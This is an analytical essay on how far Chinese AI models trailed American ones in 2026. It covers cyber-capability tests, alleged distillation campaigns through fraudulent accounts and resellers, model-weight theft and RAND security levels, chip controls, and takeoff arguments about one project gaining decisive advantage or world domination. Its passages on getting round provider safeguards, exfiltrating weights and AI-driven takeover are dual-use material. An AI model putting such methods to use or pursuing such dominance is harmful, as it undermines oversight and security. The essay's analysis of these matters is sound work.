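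The eight-month figure also has weaknesses. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so one security benchmark counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined, and it had to estimate V4's security score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. However, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Its figure also agrees with Epoch AI's scores, which imply that GPT-5 was overtaken after eight months.

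### British tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute measured a narrower ability, attacking computer systems. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. They range from problems a data analyst could solve to eight that would usually need someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) puts the gap at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

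The upper end comes from tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But they are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, and a follower that does well on separate skills may still fail to combine them. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up for each one, and that its results cover only cyber ability.

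### The effort to match Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 and V4 had matched only models released before those jumps, so UK AISI warned that the lag of four to seven months it had found did not predict how soon an open model would match the new leaders.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, three months after the jumps. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Users of the comparison site Arena preferred its web page designs to those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models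 Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on the same 32-step attack and on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to develop a working attack.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
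|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed, out of 10 | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Chrome flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but it was far behind the leaders at the most dangerous task. The two institutes called their results preliminary. They had run only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on the Chrome flaws. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap between them and K3.

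Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, expected a match for Mythos Preview in late 2026, and Elon Musk expected one in the first quarter of 2027. At the usual lag of six to eight months, a Chinese company would have matched it between October and December 2026. As of December, no published evaluation appears to show that any has, though a company could have an untested model that is good enough. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about AI risk, was still expecting a match "within months". Tang Jie's forecast has a few weeks left.

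### Why the estimates disagree

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) contrasted two views of the American lead over China. A Stanford report described the lead as largely gone, while David Sacks, a former White House adviser, put it at six to nine months. Much of this disagreement is about what to measure.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage of a test score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent. A gap in scores can shrink while the lag in time stays the same. If the leader gets 90 percent of a benchmark right and the follower 80 percent, the leader's odds of success are 2.25 times as high.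 If both then improve equally in ability, so that this ratio holds, the follower will score about 97.8 percent when the leader reaches 99, and the gap will have shrunk from ten points to about one.

Easy tasks can hide the gap between leading models and their rivals. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee business, and most of them got every function to work, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The site cost $48.99 with Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, but the test could not show which model would do better on a harder task.

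Estimates of the lag also differ because they start from different dates. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it nine months after the release and 13 months after the announcement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual estimate of seven, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are one writer's estimate, but it is hard to dispute that counting unreleased models lengthens the lag. The lag between public releases is the useful measure for customers waiting for a Chinese equivalent, but a government worried about what its rival can already do needs the longer figure.

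A country that matches one model may also be unable to run it on the same scale, just as a country that has tested a weapon may be unable to field it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. If two models needed the same compute for each answer, the American companies could run about 16 copies for every Chinese copy. Chinese models are often cheaper to use, which may offset part of this gap. UK AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But these are list prices, which a company can set low to win customers.

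Open weights make the comparison harder still, because people other than the developer can supply the compute. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models that run on local servers, according to El Financiero. Such adoption spreads Chinese models without giving the Chinese government or Moonshot any more chips.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who describe China as catching up are often thinking of its engineers, electricity or commercial success, and that none of these shows how good its best models are. That explains some of the public disagreement. Careful measurements of the lag also differ, and most of that spread seems to come from the choice of tests and dates.

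### Whether the lag is widening

Three sets of measurements cover more than one period.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models | 7 months (average, 2023 to 2025) | 6 to 7 months (late 2026) |
| UK AISI, open against closed models on cyber | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models from April and June 2026) |

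The first went up slightly, the second hardly changed and the third went down. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had also found that the general gap narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. The late-2026 figure in the second row is weaker evidence than an average over three years because it compares only two models, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which attributes it to Epoch AI.

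The best evidence of a widening gap comes from the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. In July, Kimi K3 had ranked third on the same index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which may explain part of the drop. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and American companies make distillation harder, but nobody has yet measured a lag that long at the end of 2026.

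Earlier in the year, The Decoder's article *China is falling behind in the AI race* had interpreted CAISI's test of V4 as a sign that China was losing ground. But CAISI itself wrote that the American lead tends to be about eight months, which implies a steady lead rather than a growing one. The Decoder later reported that CAISI's trend lines for cyber ability had risen for both countries since early 2025, with China consistently behind.

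A lag can also stay the same in months while the difference in ability grows. Epoch AI found that progress on its index almost doubled in speed in April 2024. A seven-month lag equalled less than five points at the earlier rate of about eight points a year, and nearly nine points at the later rate. The American lead in ability has therefore probably grown since 2023, even if China is no further behind in time.

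Most reported changes in the lag are too small to be reliable. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 points, a spread equal to almost nine months of progress. Some of that error affects every model equally and cancels out in a comparison, but enough remains to make a change of a month or two between reports unreliable. A single release can also cut the lag by months, so a measurement just before a Chinese launch can show a much longer lag than one just after it.

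The best public Chinese models very likely trailed the best public American ones throughout 2026, and the lag on broad tests was likely six to nine months. Counting unreleased models would probably add a month or two. There is no reliable sign that the lag in months has widened since early 2025. Results from late 2026 make it somewhat more likely than not that it has begun to widen, but a single strong Chinese release could reverse that.

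## How AI capability reaches rivals, and what security can protect

Chinese AI companies stayed within about six to nine months of the American leaders in 2026 with far less compute. They did this partly through their own research and partly by learning from the leaders, in ways that range from reading published papers to querying a rival's model millions of times. The times below are rough and assume the follower already has a competent laboratory.

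| Channel | What the follower gets | How soon it helps | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods, and proof that they work | Months | Engineers, data, compute for experiments and training |
| Open weights | A finished model, usually without its training data | Days | Chips to run it |
| Hiring | Tacit knowledge, including which ideas failed | Months | Compute, data, colleagues who can use the knowledge |
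| Distillation | Part of one model's ability | Weeks to months | A model of its own to train, and much further training |
| Stolen algorithms | Methods the leader has not published | Months | The same as for published research |
| Stolen weights | All of one model's ability | Days | Chips to run it |

### Papers, open models and people

Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with most of the big ideas behind current models, including scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data, and reasoning models. Rivals can often reconstruct such ideas from very little information. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although DeepMind had published only limited details.

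Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the trial and error.

Ideas also travel from followers to leaders. DeepSeek has published methods that make models cheaper to train and run, and any American company can use them. Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, finished models now move mainly from China to the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to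 generate early training data for its own model.

American companies have the advantage in hiring AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China got some of ASML's knowledge by hiring its engineers, but to do the same in AI it would have to draw researchers away from American institutions.

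### The allegations about distillation

A follower can distill a rival's model without breaking into its systems, by sending questions to the same service that customers use. Distillation once meant training a student model to match all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to possible answers, but as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, people now use the term for training on the teacher's written answers. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

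OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, first in 2025 and again in a letter to Congress on 12 February 2026. Eleven days later Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

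By September the alleged numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The counts cover different lengths of time, so daily averages make a fairer comparison.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
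| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own resale service through a shell company to collect such logs. In an earlier letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

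These counts are a poor measure of how much ability the rivals gained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The two companies kept some of these exchanges for training, but others only served customers. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and StepFun, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training figure left out the cost of distilled data.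 They were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the government was probably aware of the campaigns.

### The replies

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce had given the fullest official reply earlier, in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said that the accusations lacked any evidence and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that the accusers ignored how soon Chinese models come out after American ones.

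The argument about timing is partly right. Nathan Lambert, who studies post-training, thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 (*How distillation is used today*). But Chinese companies could have used older Claude models, and Anthropic says they mostly used those.

In June Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The second claim is true, but it does not answer the charge of using fake accounts. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime itself.

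Large-scale distillation very probably took place, but outsiders cannot check the counts because only the accusers hold the account records. The accusers also compete with the accused. Anthropic has favoured export controls for years, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, and the allegations support its case. American developers have taken other people's work too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic's motives and record are reasons to distrust its estimates of the damage, but weak reasons to think it invented the traffic. OpenAI, Google and the three agencies have made similar claims, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

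### How much distillation helps

Some of the best public evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller "student" models on the outputs of its own R1. According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A student needs to be fairly large to absorb most of what the teacher can do. DeepSeek also had all of R1's written reasoning, while a company distilling Claude has to get around Anthropic's efforts to hide Claude's reasoning.

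Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation does not take much data, since about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to distill R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude by February. Later campaigns were larger, but a follower probably gains less from each additional exchange.

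A simple formula turns this saving into time. Suppose that effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year at the frontier. A follower with *r* times less of it will trail by:

lag in years = log *r* ÷ log *g*

If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year (*g* = 10, a round number for illustration), a follower with a tenth of that compute is 12 months behind. If distillation replaces two-thirds of the compute the follower would otherwise need, the gap shrinks to 3.3 times and the lag to about six months. With faster growth at the frontier, the same saving would shorten the lag by fewer months.

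Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking. In his account, a company uses distilled answers early on to get its model started on reasoning in a new field. It then has "A TON of work" left, mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. Companies now get more of their models' final performance from that later stage. The strongest model's answers are also often not the best ones for training another model, so keeping the newest model away from a rival may achieve less than it seems.

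Distillation may also make a model look better than it is. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation is known to degrade badly over long tasks. A student model that has seen only good answers has little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, but it can still score close to its teacher on benchmarks. This fits Kimi K3's weak result on the long simulated attack in the British and American tests, though a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning would explain that result just as well.

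Anthropic argues the opposite, saying that in its own research, models improved significantly after training on fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, and picked up dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. This gives some support to the agencies' word "core", but Lambert's account and Epoch AI's numbers suggest that distillation is a valuable supplement to a large research effort.

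Defences against distillation may soon provide better evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity and runs programs to detect patterns typical of distillation. In an October update, it reported that these measures had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models that started training after October should fall clearly further behind. According to Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, any setback is likely to be temporary and to affect independent companies more than giants such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

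Even that test will be imperfect, because distillers can switch to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu AI gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. Followers can also buy conversation logs, as SenseTime allegedly did.

### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

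Stealing a model's weights ends the lag for that model at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. About 20 Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold them, and the calculations require a few more. If a closed American model is of similar size, a thief could run a copy on a few dozen chips, although serving millions of people would take far more.

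AI differs most from the Soviet bomb in what a thief can gain. The Soviet builders had the American design about four years before they had the plutonium, because they could not steal a reactor and had to build one. A model's weights already contain the results of the developer's training compute, so stealing them is more like stealing a finished bomb that the thief can duplicate for free.

A stolen model file does not show how the developer chose its data, which experiments failed or how to train the next model. Suppose a follower eight months behind steals the leader's best model, and both then continue at their old pace. The lag falls to zero, then grows by a month every month. After eight months, the follower's own work has reached the level of the stolen model, and the theft no longer helps. Over those eight months, the theft shortened the lag by four months on average. A stolen method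 that shortened the lag by only two months would provide the same total benefit after 16 months, and would keep helping until the leader's other rivals discovered and published it.

The example slightly oversimplifies, because a rival can also gain some know-how from the weights. Whoever has them can query the model without limit or fake accounts and see the reasoning that is hidden from outsiders, and so can distill it far more thoroughly than an outsider could. They could also use the model to speed up their own research.

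The publicly known thefts have mostly involved know-how. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message system and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together while he had ties to two Chinese technology companies. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Files like these can help a rival build a better data centre sooner, but only if it has the chips to put in it.

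The best-known leaks of model weights involved models that the developer had already shared. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. An intelligence service that stole a closed model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

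### RAND's five security levels

In May 2024 the RAND Corporation published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report has become the usual reference for how well a laboratory protects its models. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a building, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop.

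| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
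| 5 | A top intelligence service on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The first recommended steps are ordinary good practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights and letting few people near them. An important additional measure for the upper security levels is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A 2.8-terabyte file takes about six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. Capping outgoing data at one megabyte a second stretches the same theft to 32 days, giving the developer time to notice. The cap barely affects customers, because written answers are tiny files.

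Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach the fifth level in 2024, and that reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies. This matters because a government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would make stealing it one of its highest priorities.

The levels also cover only model weights. Limiting outgoing data does not protect an idea that fits on one page and that hundreds of employees know. A laboratory could reach the fifth level and still lose much of its lead if one well-informed employee resigned.

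### What has changed since 2024

Some companies have tightened their security in stages. In February 2025 Google DeepMind began to tie its safety rules to RAND's security levels, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it limited outgoing data and required two people to approve access to the weights. It designed these measures to protect against criminals and other attackers without state backing, and said they did not cover the most sophisticated state operations.

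Governments have been less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. American officials then focused on distillation. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that foreign distillation campaigns produce models that only appear to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject abroad.

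It is unclear what law distillation breaks, and Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. Just Security, a legal journal, has published a proposal to use trade blacklists and financial sanctions instead, on the grounds that companies' technical defences have not been enough. China has promised countermeasures if the United States goes ahead.

### Chips and fissile material

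A follower needs compute for every channel in the first table, so chip controls look like the natural equivalent of controls on fissile material. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because only ASML sells the machines that make the most advanced ones, whereas uranium turned out to exist in many countries.

The available figures suggest that the controls have kept China short of computing power. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The share falls because Nvidia's production is growing faster, so Huawei's output may still be rising. The figures leave out China's other chipmakers, and Anthropic cites them to argue for tighter controls. But executives at Chinese AI companies, who have less reason to exaggerate the shortage, have also complained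 about it.

Chinese companies also gain access to advanced chips despite the export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in South-East Asian data centres on chips that they could not legally import. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Plutonium controls had no such gap, because a bomb programme needed the material itself. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote use, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

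Commercial pressure also works against the controls. Chips have millions of legitimate buyers, which gives governments a commercial reason to loosen the controls that they never had with plutonium. In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The biggest difference between chips and plutonium is that a country with half the plutonium it needs cannot build a bomb, while an AI company with half the compute can still build a somewhat weaker model, or the same model some months later. Chip controls can therefore lengthen a follower's lag and limit how many copies of a model it can run, but they cannot keep a capable follower out altogether. In 2026, China is close behind in quality and far behind in quantity, which is about what one would expect from such controls.

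Anthropic believes that stopping both distillation and chip smuggling could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the growth rate used in the example above, losing a threefold saving from distillation would add about six months to rivals' lag of six to nine months. The resulting lag of 12 to 15 months makes the lower end of Anthropic's range plausible, but Anthropic has not shown that the upper end is plausible too.

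### The costs of secrecy

The builders of the first atomic bomb learned that secrecy can slow research and make it more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge stored enriched uranium in water without knowing that water made an accidental chain reaction much more likely, because the Army had not told them what they were handling. The plant became safer only after Los Alamos insisted on explaining the physics. AI companies have similarly begun to limit what their own staff know. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on its first reasoning model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

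Safeguards against distillation can also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says that its new safeguards may block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, and that some developers had to change their software. The American agencies suggested that companies quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but The Next Web objects that an innocent customer who looked suspicious would then get worse answers without knowing it. Users could also lose out if distillation stopped entirely. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model and finds that distillation can leave users with better models to choose from.

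Outside researchers lose more than most customers now that Anthropic hides its models' written reasoning, because they study it for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Their work can also look like distillation, since both involve sending thousands of similar questions. A closed developer decides who may test its models and how much they see, whereas anyone can examine an open-weight model.

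Secrecy makes it harder for states to judge each other's capabilities. Anyone estimating how far China lags in AI already has to allow for unreleased American models, and Chinese analysts have to guess at those models with less information. American fears of a missile gap with the Soviet Union grew out of similar guesswork.

Guarding weights interferes less with research and safety work than guarding know-how does. A company can secure its weights and still publish its safety research and let outsiders test the model. To protect its methods, it has to restrict what its own researchers tell each other, and other laboratories would need some of those methods to make their models safe.

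## Whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks

How much the American lead of six to nine months matters depends on how the pace of progress changes. If AI begins to do much of the research that improves AI, both sides could speed up together, or the leader could speed up first and pull away.

### Bostrom's argument from speed

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a project as having a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He expected rival projects to be a few months to a few years apart. Whether that lag would give the leader such an advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called the takeoff.

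According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom considered slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes to days. A follower six months behind would have nothing comparable by the time the leader finished a fast takeoff, but would stay close throughout a slow one. In a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

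Bostrom described the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

Once AI supplies most of the research effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If the difficulty of making improvements stays constant, capability then grows exponentially. If the follower is always six months behind, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month.

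Improvements may get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easier ones first. Another problem, raised by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, is that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that other projects are advancing at a similar speed.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output even if it became 10,000 times as productive.

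### Kokotajlo's 30-year lead

Paul Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded from this that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) accepts Christiano's pace but rejects that conclusion.

He began with history. Several times in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. He thought that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a proportionally shorter one should be enough when progress is faster:

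30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years

30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years, or less than four months

Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than everybody else combined. In his model, each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secrets and all published discoveries. The project with the most secrets can therefore use the most ideas, even if the rest of the world discovers more in total.

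He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. His example was the Soviet bomb, which came four years after the American one despite Soviet spying. He also did not expect a secretive project to run out of money, since DeepMind had lost money for years with its parent company's support. He saw a chance of 30 percent or more that a single project could gain a decisive advantage, even at Christiano's speeds.

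The historical claim is reasonable, but it is still a guess, because nobody can test a war between armies from different decades. The division by 10 or 100 is weaker, because it assumes that everything a conqueror needs speeds up equally. If research runs 100 times faster but factories run only 10 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years may be too short to build the weapons.

### Kokotajlo's retraction

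In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he advised the LessWrong forum against including the original essay in its review of 2019 posts. He had confused a lead in ideas with a clock-time lead. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries that the leader can use and the follower cannot. A clock-time lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position:

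clock-time lead = lead in ideas ÷ follower's speed

A follower that is 90 ideas behind and gains 30 a year is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months to gain the same 90. The leader's lead, measured in time, has shrunk by nine-tenths even though none of its secrets have leaked.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second still passes every point three seconds after the first. Projects would behave this way if they all kept their ideas secret. More realistically, the leader might make only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and get the rest from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows slightly, but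 the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. Many readers had disputed this step, but as far as he could tell none had found the mistake.

Despite what he retracted, he still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive at these speeds, and that leads of that length were fairly common. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead for its lead to be decisive.

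One reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If it does depend on ideas, a shrinking lead in time is less reassuring, because the leader's systems could be as superior as before, although the leader would have less time to exploit them.

### An eight-month lead and a fourfold speed-up

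Suppose the leader is eight months ahead when research becomes four times as fast for both sides. The follower now makes four months' worth of progress, at the old pace, every month, so it reaches the leader's old position in two months. By then the leader has advanced another eight months' worth. The gap in ability is the same, but the lead in calendar time has fallen from eight months to two.

If only the leader speeds up, it pulls ahead by an extra three months' worth of progress each month. After eight months the gap, measured in months of progress at the old rate, is:

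8 + 8 × (4 − 1) = 32 months

The follower might also speed up later, once its own models are good enough to do the research. In that case it reaches the leader's old position after eight months and then accelerates as the leader did.

| Who speeds up fourfold | Gap after eight months, in months of progress at the old rate | Clock-time lead at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 8 months |
| Both at once | 8 | 2 months |
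| The leader only | 32 | 32 months |
| The leader at once, the follower eight months later | 32 | 8 months |

The last row matches Kokotajlo's two cars without the wind. The follower is no further behind in time than at the start, but the gap in ability is four times as large. Real followers probably do somewhat better, because published methods, open-weight models and distillation help them before their own models reach the leader's old level. A shortage of compute hinders them.

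The lags measured so far can't show which row is closest. After progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, the time China took to overtake a leading model fell from 14 months to between seven and nine, roughly as expected if both sides had sped up together. But there is only one earlier lag to compare against, and it may have been longer because Chinese companies were still learning to build such models in 2023.

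### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also turn a lead in AI into dominance by growing faster than everybody else. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

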